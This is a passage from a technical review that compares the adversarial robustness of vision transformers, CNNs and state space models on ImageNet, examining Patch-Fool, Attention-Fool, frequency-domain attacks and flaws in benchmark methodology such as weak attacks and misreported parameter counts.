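The ResNets' scores are also uneven. ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have almost the same clean accuracy, but ResNet-152 scores 11.7 points higher under AutoAttack. ResNet-101 scores only 2.5 points higher than ResNet-50. AutoAttack scores are more than nine points below PGD-20 scores for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, but only 2.5 points below for ResNet-152 and 0.3 for ResNet-18. The appendix does not explain these differences, and with one checkpoint per architecture it is hard to tell whether they come from depth or from the particular weights tested.

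### Newer transformers lead by less

The biggest change from the 2021 studies comes from adding Swin and LeViT. Swin-T has higher clean accuracy than DeiT-S (80.96% against 79.53%), but under PGD-20 at 0.001 its accuracy falls to 38.80%, 14.9 points below DeiT-S. Among the larger models, Swin-B trails DeiT-B by 5.0 points.

The next table compares three small transformers with ResNet-50 at 0.001. The leads are in percentage points of robust accuracy.

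| Model | Lead, PGD-20 | Lead, AutoAttack | Survival rate, PGD-20 | Survival rate, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 18.7 | 26.5 | 67.5% | 65.2% |
| Swin-T | 3.8 | 10.4 | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| LeViT-256 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 44.6% | 38.3% |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 46.0% | 33.4% |

Under PGD-20, clean accuracy accounts for 2.2 to 2.3 points of Swin-T's 3.8-point lead. LeViT-256 leads only because it classifies more clean images correctly, and it loses a slightly larger share of them under attack than ResNet-50 does. Under AutoAttack, both transformers have a real advantage, though a much smaller one than DeiT-S has. The early designs were therefore misleading, because they made transformers as a family look more robust than the newer ones are.

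Fu and colleagues report that transformers are "consistently more robust" than CNNs of comparable complexity. Without the qualification about complexity, the claim would be false, because under AutoAttack at 0.001, ResNet-152 beats four of the eight transformers (DeiT-Ti, Swin-T and both LeViTs), all of which are smaller.

They conclude that global self-attention itself protects well against existing attacks. The ranking fits that idea, since DeiT has global attention, Swin restricts it to local windows and LeViT adds convolutions. It also agrees with what Shao and colleagues had found for their hybrids. But Swin and LeViT differ from DeiT in other ways too. Both shrink their feature maps from stage to stage, for instance, and LeViT also uses a different activation function and normalization. No experiment in the appendix changes only the attention.

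The other evidence is a picture of DeiT-S's attention maps, which look much the same for a clean image and for one attacked by PGD-20 with a budget of 0.003. This is weak support for the idea that stable attention protects the model. At that budget, PGD-20 cuts DeiT-S's accuracy from 79.53% to 11.40%, so it overturns about six in seven of the model's correct answers. If the attention maps usually change this little, a model's attention can stay stable even when the attack makes its answer wrong.

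### Two attacks that were too weak

The Carlini-Wagner results seem to add two more tests that favour transformers. They add very little, because both attacks missed many vulnerable images.

At a perturbation limit of 0.003, DeiT-S has 44.22% accuracy under CW-L∞ and 7.70% under AutoAttack. CW-L∞ therefore overstates the model's robust accuracy by at least 36.5 points, compared with at least 12.2 for ResNet-50. This increases DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 from 6.5 points under AutoAttack to 30.8 under CW-L∞. At a limit of 0.005, DeiT-S has 34.65% accuracy under CW-L∞ and 2.91% under PGD-20.

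The benchmark was meant to correct for weak attacks, but they still distort some of its results, most of all for LeViT. LeViT-384 has the highest score of all 13 models under both CW-L2 and CW-L∞, but its score falls from 50.22% under CW-L∞ to 2.50% under AutoAttack. Because LeViT-384 has convolutional features, its Carlini-Wagner scores contradict the finding that such features make transformers more vulnerable.

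The appendix also gives no budget for the CW-L2 scores. Readers need to know any limit on the change before they can interpret the scores, and if there was none, the 43.78% for DeiT-S mainly shows where the search stopped.

### Old CNNs and unequal recipes

Fu and colleagues updated the transformers but kept ResNet and VGG as the only CNNs. ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, came out too late for them to include. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) reports that an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-T kept 46.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 36.7% for a ResNet-50 with GELU. Both were trained with the same number of attack steps and tested on 1,000 images. Fu and colleagues' benchmark therefore supports a claim about transformers and older CNNs, but it provides little evidence about CNNs in general.

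Using official weights fixed the problem of low clean accuracy but introduced differences in training. ResNet-50's clean accuracy of 76.15% suggests that it used torchvision's V1 weights, which were trained for 90 epochs, compared with 300 for DeiT. LeViT had the most extensive training. According to *LeViT* (2021), its official models were trained for 1,000 epochs with distillation, in which a network also learns from the outputs of an already trained network, in this case a CNN called RegNetY-16GF.

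Fu and colleagues left out the distilled versions of DeiT to keep the comparison fair, but they used LeViT models trained with distillation. Distillation raised the smallest LeViT's clean accuracy by 2.2 points in a 100-epoch test, but its effect on LeViT's robustness is unknown.

Differences in training could affect the main result. In Gavrikov and Keuper's tests, torchvision's newer (V2) ResNet-50 weights kept 21.5 points more accuracy than the original weights under PGD-40 with a budget of about 0.002. That gap is larger than DeiT-S's lead under PGD-20, although the attacks and budgets differ. Running the benchmark again with the V2 weights would be an easy and useful check.

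Liu and colleagues criticize RobustART, another benchmark, for training every model with the same recipe, because the resulting models fall short of the best available.

### Budgets below the usual one

The largest budget in the benchmark, 0.005, is about 1.3 grey levels, or less than a third of the usual 4/255. At 0.005, no model has more than 2.91% accuracy under PGD-20, and there is no AutoAttack result. Differences between accuracies this low, such as 0.42% for ResNet-101 and 0.24% for LeViT-384, mean little.

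Raising the budget to 4/255 would not have helped, because ordinarily trained models score zero there. Researchers who use that budget test adversarially trained models, as *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still does. The benchmark's result may not carry over to those models.

Another experiment in the same appendix suggests it carries over poorly. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and tested them with PGD at smaller budgets.

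| Model and training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 0.2/255 | Survival rate | PGD, 2/255 | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ordinary | 72.02% | 44.11% | 61.2% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 71.78% | 30.49% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeiT-Ti, adversarial | 66.35% | 64.46% | 97.2% | 41.83% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 60.13% | 58.57% | 97.4% | 37.18% | 61.8% |

With ordinary training, DeiT-Ti's lead of 13.6 points at 0.2/255 comes almost entirely from its higher survival rate. After adversarial training, the two models' survival rates are nearly equal. DeiT-Ti still leads by 4.7 points at 2/255, but its higher clean accuracy accounts for 3.8 to 3.9 of those points. This comparison covers only one pair of small models, tested only with PGD, and AutoAttack might show a larger gap. The result agrees with the tie that Bai and colleagues found between DeiT-S and a ResNet-50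 with GELU.

### Parameter counts that are really file sizes

The benchmark also lists parameter counts, but those for the ResNets are wrong. It gives ResNet-50 98 million parameters, whereas Bai and colleagues give about 25 million. The 98 is probably the size of the weights file in megabytes, which PyTorch's documentation lists as 97.8 MB.

| Model | Figure in the benchmark | Parameters (millions) | Size of weight file (MB) |
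|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23M | 11.7 | 44.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 98M | 25.6 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 170M | 44.5 | 170.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 230M | 60.2 | 230.4 |
| VGG-16 | 134M | 138.4 | 527.8 |

The benchmark's parameter counts for the three larger ResNets match their file sizes in megabytes. A weight normally takes four bytes, so the file size in megabytes is nearly four times the parameter count in millions. ResNet-18's figure of 23M matches neither its file size nor its true parameter count, and is about twice the true count. VGG-16's figure is close to the parameter count that PyTorch lists, and the transformers' figures are also parameter counts, so only the ResNets look too large.

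The appendix claims that DeiT-Ti is about as robust as ResNet-152 with 46 times fewer parameters. That ratio comes from dividing 230 million by 5 million, but ResNet-152 has 60.2 million parameters. The correct ratio is about 12, or about 10 if DeiT-Ti has the 5.9 million parameters listed in *LeViT*. The error doesn't affect the claim that DeiT-Ti needs 9.17 times less computation.

The part of the claim about robustness is correct. DeiT-Ti's clean accuracy is 6.3 points lower than ResNet-152's, but the gap is only 0.6 points under PGD-20 at 0.001 and 1.3 points under AutoAttack.

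Correcting the parameter counts slightly strengthens a related finding, that size affects robustness less in DeiT than in ResNet. ResNet-152 has about five times as many parameters as ResNet-18, not ten times as the benchmark's figures imply, and its accuracy under PGD-20 is 19.5 points higher. DeiT-B has about 17 times as many parameters as DeiT-Ti, but its accuracy is only 10.7 points higher.

The correction also changes which models count as similar in size. ResNet-152 no longer looks far larger than every transformer in the benchmark, and its closest match is Swin-S, with 50 million parameters. Swin-S leads ResNet-152 by 5.1 points under PGD-20 and by only 3.7 under AutoAttack, where the larger DeiT-B leads it by 11.5.

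## Attacks built for one architecture can reverse the ranking

Even a well-tuned attack can miss an architecture's weaknesses, either because its search doesn't find harmful changes that the threat model permits or because the threat model excludes them. Fu and colleagues suspected that standard attacks are better suited to CNNs than to transformers, and built Patch-Fool to target self-attention.

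### How Patch-Fool works

Patch-Fool changes a single patch of the image and sets no limit on how far its pixels may move. Fu and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{p,\ \mathbf{E}}\ J\big(\mathbf{X}+\mathbb{1}_p\odot\mathbf{E},\ y\big)$$

where **X** is the image as a list of 196 patches, **E** is the change, y is the correct label and J is the loss. The factor 𝟙ₚ is 1 for patch p and 0 for every other patch, so only patch p changes.

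The attack first chooses p. Each self-attention layer contains several heads, which compute attention in parallel. Let $a_j^{(l,h,i)}$ be the weight that patch i gives to patch j in head h of layer l. The total attention that patch j draws in that layer is

$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i}a_j^{(l,h,i)}$$

Patch-Fool picks the patch with the highest total in layer 5. Deeper layers work less well for this because each element there already mixes information from many patches. The choice among the first six layers matters little, since DeiT-B's robust accuracy stayed between 21.0% and 24.0% with any of them.

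The attack then optimizes the pixels. Its loss adds the attention drawn by the chosen patch to the usual cross-entropy:

$$J=J_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\sum_l J^{(l)}_{\mathrm{ATTN}},\qquad J^{(l)}_{\mathrm{ATTN}}=\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)}$$

with α = 0.002. The two goals can conflict, since a change that attracts more attention may also make the correct answer more likely. Write g for the gradient of the cross-entropy and gₗ for the gradient of the attention term in layer l. The update direction is

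$$\delta_{\mathbf{E}}=g+\alpha\sum_l\big(g_l-\beta_l\,g\big),\qquad \beta_l=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \langle g,g_l\rangle>0\\[2pt] \langle g,g_l\rangle/\|g\|^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the gradients agree, the attack adds them. If they disagree, it first removes the part of gₗ that points against g. For example, if g = (1, 0) and gₗ = (−3, 2), then βₗ is −3 and the attack removes (−3, 0), leaving (0, 2), which no longer works against misclassification. Patch-Fool repeats this for 250 steps.

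A ResNet has no attention weights, so Fu and colleagues attack it with cross-entropy alone and choose the patch by saliency, the average size of the gradient over the patch's pixels.

### DeiT falls behind ResNet

When Fu and colleagues attacked one patch, DeiT-S scored 16.31 points below ResNet-50, although it had led by 18.7 points under PGD-20. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent for three ways of choosing the patch, all using only cross-entropy loss.

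| Model | Random patch | Most salient patch | Patch drawing most attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 6.49 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 11.70 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 24.67 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 | – |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 | – |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 | – |

By these figures, DeiT-S is 17.75 points behind ResNet-50, slightly more than the 16.31 points given in the text. A 16.31-point gap would imply 7.69% for DeiT-S. If the 7.69% comes from the full attack, the attention term made the attack a little weaker on DeiT-S.

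The reversal is much less clear for the largest models. With the patch choice most effective against each model, DeiT-B and ResNet-152 differ by half a point, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.8 points on each figure. Adding the attention term lowers DeiT-B to 18.95% and puts ResNet-152 3.7 points ahead.

That 18.95% depends on how the attack combines its two losses. When Fu and colleagues added the losses without removing the conflict between them, DeiT-B kept 63.46% accuracy, nearly three times the 22.12% it kept under cross-entropy alone. By itself, that result would have made DeiT-B look 41 points more robust than ResNet-152. An attack designed for an architecture can therefore be weaker against it than a standard attack, so the attack's developers need to run both.

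The table also shows that attention accounts for only a small part of the attack's success. Even with a random patch and the ordinary loss, DeiT-S trails ResNet-50 by 24 points. Most of the reversal comes from the threat model, which lets the attacker change one small square without limit.

The ResNet figures may still be too high, because Fu and colleagues try only one patch position per image and restrict it to the transformer's 14 × 14 grid of patches. That grid has no special meaning for a CNN, and it includes only 196 of the 43,681 positions where a 16 × 16 square fits in a 224 × 224 image.

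### Fewer pixels or smaller changes restore the order

Two variants of the attack show how extreme the change has to be. Sparse Patch-Fool limits the number of altered pixels. It learns a mask **M** of zeros and ones along with the change:

$$\max_{p,\ \mathbf{E},\ \mathbf{M}}\ J\big(\mathbf{X}+\mathbb{1}_p\odot(\mathbf{M}\circ\mathbf{E}),\ y\big)\quad\text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } \mathbf{M}$$

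During the attack, each mask entry has a continuous score, and only the k highest-scoring entries are treated as ones. Fu and colleagues ran the attack with the altered pixels either confined to one 256-pixel patch or spread over any number of patches. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Altered pixels (approximate) | DeiT-S, one patch | ResNet-50, one patch | DeiT-S, anywhere | ResNet-50, anywhere |
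|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.99 | 57.01 | 68.39 | 49.20 |
| 50 | 59.74 | 48.96 | 51.44 | 24.16 |
| 150 | 26.84 | 30.69 | 14.02 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 16.63 | 26.52 | 6.77 | 0.36 |
| 250 | 7.89 | 24.00 | 3.57 | 0.16 |

DeiT-S is more robust in every comparison where the attacker can scatter the altered pixels. When they must all fall within a single patch, the ranking reverses at some point between 50 and 150 pixels. For the larger models it reverses later. With 200 pixels altered in one patch, DeiT-B still leads ResNet-152 by 32.1% to 25.1%.

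Some of the scattered results are inconsistent. An attack that can use all 196 patches can do everything that one limited to 32 can, so robust accuracy should be no higher against it. But with 25 pixels, ResNet-50's robust accuracy was 38.54% when the attack could use 32 patches and 49.20% when it could use all 196. The search evidently worked less well with more patches to choose from, so the higher figure overstates ResNet-50's robustness by at least 10.66 points. DeiT-S's lead with 25 scattered pixels is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

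Mild Patch-Fool limits the size of the change instead. The table again gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Largest change per colour value | DeiT-S, one patch | ResNet-50, one patch | DeiT-S, four patches | ResNet-50, four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 | 28.33 | 15.02 |
| 16/255 | 60.62 | 43.71 | 7.25 | 5.85 |
| 32/255 | 45.83 | 35.18 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| 64/255 | 30.77 | 29.17 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
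| 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| No limit | 6.25 | 24.00 | 0.00 | 1.04 |

With one patch, DeiT-S falls behind only when the attacker may change a colour value by more than a quarter of its full range. With an L2 budget, it falls behind somewhere between 2 and 4. The largest change PGD-20 could make at its smallest budget, 0.001 to every colour value in the image, has an L2 size of 0.39, so the attacker needs a change roughly five to ten times as large.

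Adversarial training narrows the gap. With one patch attacked, accuracy was 4.0% for the ordinary DeiT-Ti and 12.7% for the ordinary ResNet-18. After training against whole-image changes of up to 4/255, the figures rose to 22.5% and 23.5%, respectively. With two patches attacked, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 had a larger lead, at 11.6% to 6.3%.

### How much depends on the patch grid

Fu and colleagues compared official weights that had been trained differently, and the squares they altered lined up with the patches into which DeiT divides an image. Gu, Tresp and Qin addressed both problems in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021). They trained ResNet-50 with the same recipe as DeiT-small, and ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-tiny. They optimized one unbounded patch with cross-entropy for 10,000 steps and used only images that both models had classified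 correctly.

One aligned patch fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. The rates were 63.3% and 39.4% for the smaller pair. The ranking therefore still reverses when the models are trained equally and tested on the same images, with an attack that ignores attention.

When Gu and colleagues placed the square at random, so that it could straddle several of DeiT's patches, the rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. If placement relative to the grid doesn't affect ResNet-50, alignment accounts for about 14 points of the 31-point gap between the models, and the other 17 or so remain without it.

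Moving a finished patch weakens the attack much more than optimizing a new one out of alignment with the model's patch grid. Patches made for DeiT-small fooled it on less than 0.3% of images when shifted by one pixel. When shifted by 16 pixels, to exactly cover the neighbouring input patch, they still worked on about 8%. Patches made for ResNet-50 failed after any shift. An attacker who can't control the position exactly therefore gains little from either model's weakness, at least with this method. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) aims to remove the need for alignment.

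The patch's position could also bias a comparison. DeiT was about equally vulnerable wherever the patch was placed, but ResNet was most vulnerable near the centre, even on photographs whose main object was in a corner. A test that puts every patch in a corner therefore makes ResNet look more robust than a test that puts every patch in the centre.

Gu and colleagues also found the opposite ranking for patches damaged by noise, blur and similar corruptions. With 32 corrupted patches, DeiT-small misclassified 1.8% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 3.7%. With all 196 patches corrupted, they misclassified 38.9% and 49.8%. Although Fu and colleagues note that a Patch-Fool image looks like the product of a faulty sensor or a damaged lens, their results shouldn't be used to predict how models handle real sensor faults, which nobody has optimized against the model.

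The two studies disagree on whether DeiT-tiny or ResNet-18 is more robust when pixel changes are limited to about 8/255. By changing a single patch, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. Under Mild Patch-Fool, DeiT-tiny lost about 20% of its correct answers and ResNet-18 lost 37%. The studies chose patches and optimized pixels differently, but training is also a likely cause, because Gu and colleagues' ResNet-18 was trained with DeiT's stronger augmentation.

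### Whether attention is the weak point

Two comparisons by Gu and colleagues suggest that attention, more than the division into patches, makes DeiT vulnerable. MLP-Mixer divides images in the same way but has no attention, and one patch fooled it at a rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. Swin has attention, but confines it to local windows, and it was about as robust as the CNNs. LeViT, the hybrid, fell between the CNNs and the plain transformers. These networks differ in other ways too, so Gu and colleagues also changed the attention directly. They divided the scores Z from which DeiT computes its attention weights by a temperature T greater than 1:

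$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)}$$

This spreads attention more evenly, so a single patch can't dominate. It made DeiT more robust to adversarial patches with little loss of clean accuracy.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain why an ordinary attack might not exploit this weakness fully. A self-attention head multiplies its inputs X by attention weights A(X), which themselves depend on X. By the product rule, its gradient has one part that passes through the weights and another that passes through the inputs:

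$$\nabla_X\big[A(X)\,X\,W_V\big]=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X+A(X)\,\mathbf{1}_X\big]\,W_V$$

The attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1. When one score is far above the others, small changes to the scores barely alter the shares. In trained ViTs and DeiTs, the part of the gradient that passes through the weights was typically about a twentieth the size of the other part. PGD therefore changes the input almost as if the weights were fixed, and it rarely redirects attention.

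Their attack, Attention-Fool, works on the scores before the softmax. For a patch at position i*, it raises the average score

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}B_{j i^*},\qquad B=\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where Q and K are the queries and keys, whose products determine how much attention each patch pays to each other patch, and dₖ is their length. Another version targets only the extra element that the transformer uses for classification. Lovisotto and colleagues put a 16 × 16 patch in the top left corner of 1,000 images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

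| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| Patch-RS, a random search without gradients | 70.8 | 49.8 | 57.3 |
| PGD-250 with cross-entropy | 55.1 | 13.5 | 36.0 |
| The same with momentum | 49.0 | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| Momentum and Attention-Fool | – | 0.1 | 13.1 |
| Patch-Fool's loss | – | 17.5 | 52.9 |

ResNet-50 leads under every attack tested on all three models, including a search that uses neither gradients nor attention. Improving the optimization with momentum, which averages recent gradients, raised its lead over DeiT-B from 19 to 32 points. Attention-Fool added less than four more.

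The corner position favours the CNN here, as Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge. Patch-Fool's loss also did much worse in their tests than plain cross-entropy with momentum. They had dropped Patch-Fool's patch selection and replaced its optimizer to compare the losses alone. Their 52.9% for DeiT-B is closer to the 63.46% that Fu and colleagues got by naively adding the losses than to the 18.95% that Fu and colleagues finally reached. The loss seems to work only with careful optimization.

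### Patch attacks that give other rankings

The term "patch attack" can refer to very different threats. The Texture Patch Attack pastes textures onto an image rather than freely optimized pixels. DeiT-S was more robust to it than ResNet-50 until ResNet-50 was trained with the same augmentation as DeiT-S.

*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) also favours transformers. ResNet-50's accuracy was 60.85% under its patches and 12.49% when the images also contained impulse noise. Against ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded on 0.71% of images without the noise and 5.70% with it. Those rates are far below the 61.5% that Gu and colleagues reached on DeiT-small with a patch optimized for each image, which suggests that the newer study's patches make little use of transformers' weaknesses.

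In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) applied attack techniques developed for CNNs to four ViTs trained to recognize whether a picture contains a person. Their realistic adversarial patches succeeded on 40.04% of attempts against one model and 99.97% against another. Both models were base-size ViTs with 16 × 16 input patches, but their pre-training differed. A CNN could therefore have appeared more robust than one ViT and less robust than the other.

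### The same budget with a different search

Patch-Fool changes both the attack and the threat model. Two other studies keep the same measure of how much the attacker changes the input and alter only the search, so any reversal means the standard search missed some successful attacks.

In *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024) consider an attacker who can submit images but sees only the predicted category. Their attack, AdvViT, divides the image into 16 × 16 squares and converts each square into frequencies. It alters only the nine lowest frequencies in each colour channel of a square, and makes larger changes in squares with more variation, where the changes are harder to see. AdvViT+ adds these steps to an existing attack, Sign-OPT+.

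The table gives attack success rates in per cent on 100 images. An attack succeeds if it changes the model's prediction while altering the image by an L2 distance of at most 5. The last row uses the best of the eight attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested on each model.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 67 | 85 | 11 | 21 | 22 |
| Sign-OPT+ | 67 | 82 | 45 | 46 | 53 |
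| SurFree | 70 | 74 | 60 | 59 | 47 |
| AdvViT+ | 58 | 75 | 72 | 60 | 70 |
| Strongest of eight | 70 | 85 | 72 | 60 | 70 |

DeiT-S looks far more robust than ResNet-50 under Sign-OPT but less robust under AdvViT+. Neither comparison is fair, because each uses an attack that works badly on one of the models. With the strongest attack for each model, the rates are 70% and 72%, a difference well within the sampling error of about 4.5 points on each figure. The results support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that transformers are not always more robust in this setting, but don't show that transformers are less robust.

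AdvViT+ needed the smallest changes against DeiT-Ti when its squares matched the model's 16 × 16 patches. The average L2 change was 3.18, compared with 3.65 for 8 × 8 squares and 3.70 for 20 × 20. Restricting the attack to low frequencies had a larger effect, raising the success rate against DeiT-S from 13% to 63% before any weighting by variation.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, studied frequencies directly. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The magnitude M of each wave is its strength, and the phase φ determines where its peaks fall. Their framework can alter the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels:

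$$X'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M\otimes\delta_{\mathrm{mag}})\,e^{\,j(\phi+\delta_{\mathrm{phase}})}\big\}+\delta_{\mathrm{pixel}}$$

with limits that keep magnitudes and pixel values valid. The attack minimizes λ times the L2 size of the change minus the cross-entropy, so a smaller λ allows a stronger attack. Kim and colleagues compare attacks by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the attacked image is closer to the original. At 45 dB the typical change is about 1.4 grey levels, and at 50 dB about 0.8.

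For changes larger than that, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets when the attack altered pixels, but less robust when it altered magnitudes or phases. For smaller changes, all the transformers were more robust than the ResNets under the pixel attack, and ViT and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets under the magnitude and phase attacks.

The phase attack was the strongest of the three against ViT and Swin-B. A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, so a perfect pixel attack would never do worse at the same PSNR. The pixel attack tested here did worse, which shows that the usual search overestimates these transformers' robustness. Searches in the frequency domain have the same problem. Against ResNet-50, a phase attack restricted to high frequencies beat one that could use all frequencies.

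Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to the information each model family uses. They combined the phases of one photograph with the magnitudes of another. ViT-B assigned 33.92% of these mixtures to the category of the photograph that supplied the phases, while ResNet-50 did so for only 2.04%. Both models rarely chose the category of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes. Phase attacks changed mainly low frequencies when the target was a transformer and high frequencies when it was ResNet-50, which agrees with the frequency experiments of Shao and colleagues.

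A second, weaker explanation, from Kim and colleagues, is that a transformer responds very non-linearly to pixel changes and that altering phases, itself a non-linear operation, gets around this. They tested it by moving in a straight line from the original image to the attacked one and measuring how sharply the network's internal features changed direction. The change was less sharp for phase attacks. But a straight line between two images is a linear change of pixels whichever attack produced the second image, so the test doesn't follow the phase attack's path.

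Later work supports the link with frequency. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) attributes the harm from adversarial examples to middle and high frequencies in CNNs and to low and middle frequencies in ViTs. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes ViT, DeiT and Swin as especially vulnerable to phase changes.

### Rankings that change with the norm

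A threat model also specifies a norm, which measures the size of the changes to an image, and the choice of norm can reverse a ranking after adversarial training. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per colour value (the L∞ norm). They then tested the trained models with L∞, L2 and L1 budgets and computed a worst-case score, which counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

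The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven architectures, with two versions of the transformer PVTv2. CvT is a transformer with convolutional components.

| Model | Clean | L∞, AutoAttack | L2, PGD | L1, PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2, 4 × 4 patches | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| PVTv2, 1 × 1 patches | 87.50 | 46.58 | 23.47 | 24.76 | 21.10 |
| ViT | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
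| Swin | 80.44 | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| CvT | 73.76 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |
| VGG | 84.30 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
| WideResNet | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| ResNet | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |

ResNet leads the 4 × 4 version of PVTv2 by 7 points under L∞ attacks but trails it by 30 points under L1 attacks. ViT showed a similar pattern in Singh and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

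Architecture families explain only part of this. VGG, a CNN, slightly beats Swin on all four robustness scores, and CvT has the lowest worst-case score of the 20 models. Changing only the patch size removes most of the difference between PVTv2 and ResNet. With 1 × 1 patches, PVTv2's clean accuracy is almost the same as ResNet's, its L∞ score is about a point higher, and its L1 lead shrinks from 30 points to 9.

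Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that CNNs overfit to the attack used in training, and that transformers avoid this because attention layers have more weights close to zero. The evidence that these weights matter is thin. Pushing ResNet's weights towards zero during training improved its worst-case score by only about 2 points. On ImageNet, 95% of ViT's weights and 92% of ResNet's were close to zero, yet ViT's worst-case score was 24.8% and ResNet's was 20.1%.

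The L1 and L2 scores also come from PGD alone. Under L∞, AutoAttack lowered the models' accuracy 7 to 11 points further than PGD did, so stronger L1 and L2 attacks could reorder some models with close scores, though they probably wouldn't reverse a 30-point gap.

### What one threat model can establish

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still describes the literature on transformers and CNNs as conflicting. Many of the findings are compatible once the threat model for each is specified. For example, DeiT-S can be more robust than ResNet-50 to tiny changes across the image but less robust to arbitrary changes to a single patch.

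Whether such a ranking matters depends on what a real attacker can do. An attacker who can edit the image file may prefer small changes that nobody will notice. One who can only put a sticker in front of a camera can't make tiny changes to every pixel or align the sticker with the patch grid, but doesn't need to hide it.

A worst-case score over several threat models still requires a choice, because the ranking depends on the budgets used. Fu and colleagues' results give upper limits on such a score, since a model that must resist two attacks can't score higher than it does against the harder one.

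| Attacks the model must resist | DeiT-S, at most | ResNet-50, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One free patch, or 0.001 everywhere | 6.25% | 24.00% |
| One free patch, or 0.003 everywhere | 6.25% | 1.23% |

Raising the whole-image budget from a quarter to three quarters of a grey level changes which model has the higher limit. The actual scores could be lower than these limits because the two attacks may succeed on different images. Only image-by-image results would show which model scores higher.

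## Whether comparisons of newer architectures repeat the faults

Six studies published between 2024 and 2026 test newer architectures or compare many at once. Only one reports results under all four parts of AutoAttack, and in that study the ranking changed. The others rely mostly on FGSM and PGD, or on two parts of AutoAttack. Three of the six concern state space models, which now compete with both CNNs and transformers.

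### How a state space model reads an image

A state space model reads its input as a sequence and keeps a running summary of it, the hidden state h. At each step t it updates the state with the new input x and produces an output y:

$$h_t=\bar{A}\,h_{t-1}+\bar{B}\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

Ā determines how much of the old state remains, B̄ how strongly the new input enters, and C how the model computes its output from the state. If the state is a single number and Ā is 0.9, about 35% of an input's contribution remains after ten steps. Early models such as S4 use the same values at every step. Mamba, introduced in 2023, computes B, C and a step size Δ from the input. Since Ā = exp(ΔA) and A is in practice negative, the model keeps less of its old state when Δ is larger. VMamba applies this to images by scanning the patches along four paths, two vertical and two horizontal. Its computation grows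 in proportion to the number of patches, while that of full self-attention grows with the square of that number.

The first two studies of these models' robustness on ImageNet were *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (Du, Li and Xu, 2024) and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024). *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies adversarial training. In the table below, MambaVision is a hybrid of Mamba and a transformer, and MI-FGSM is a repeated FGSM with momentum.

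| | Du and colleagues | Malik and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| State space models | VMamba | VMamba, MambaVision | S4, DSS, S5, Mega, Mamba |
| Main rivals | ViT, DeiT, Swin | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT, Swin | None; compared with each other |
| Weights | Apparently public ImageNet weights | Public ImageNet weights | Small models trained from scratch |
| Attacks | FGSM, PGD-5, Patch-Fool | FGSM, PGD-20, MI-FGSM | PGD-10, AutoAttack |
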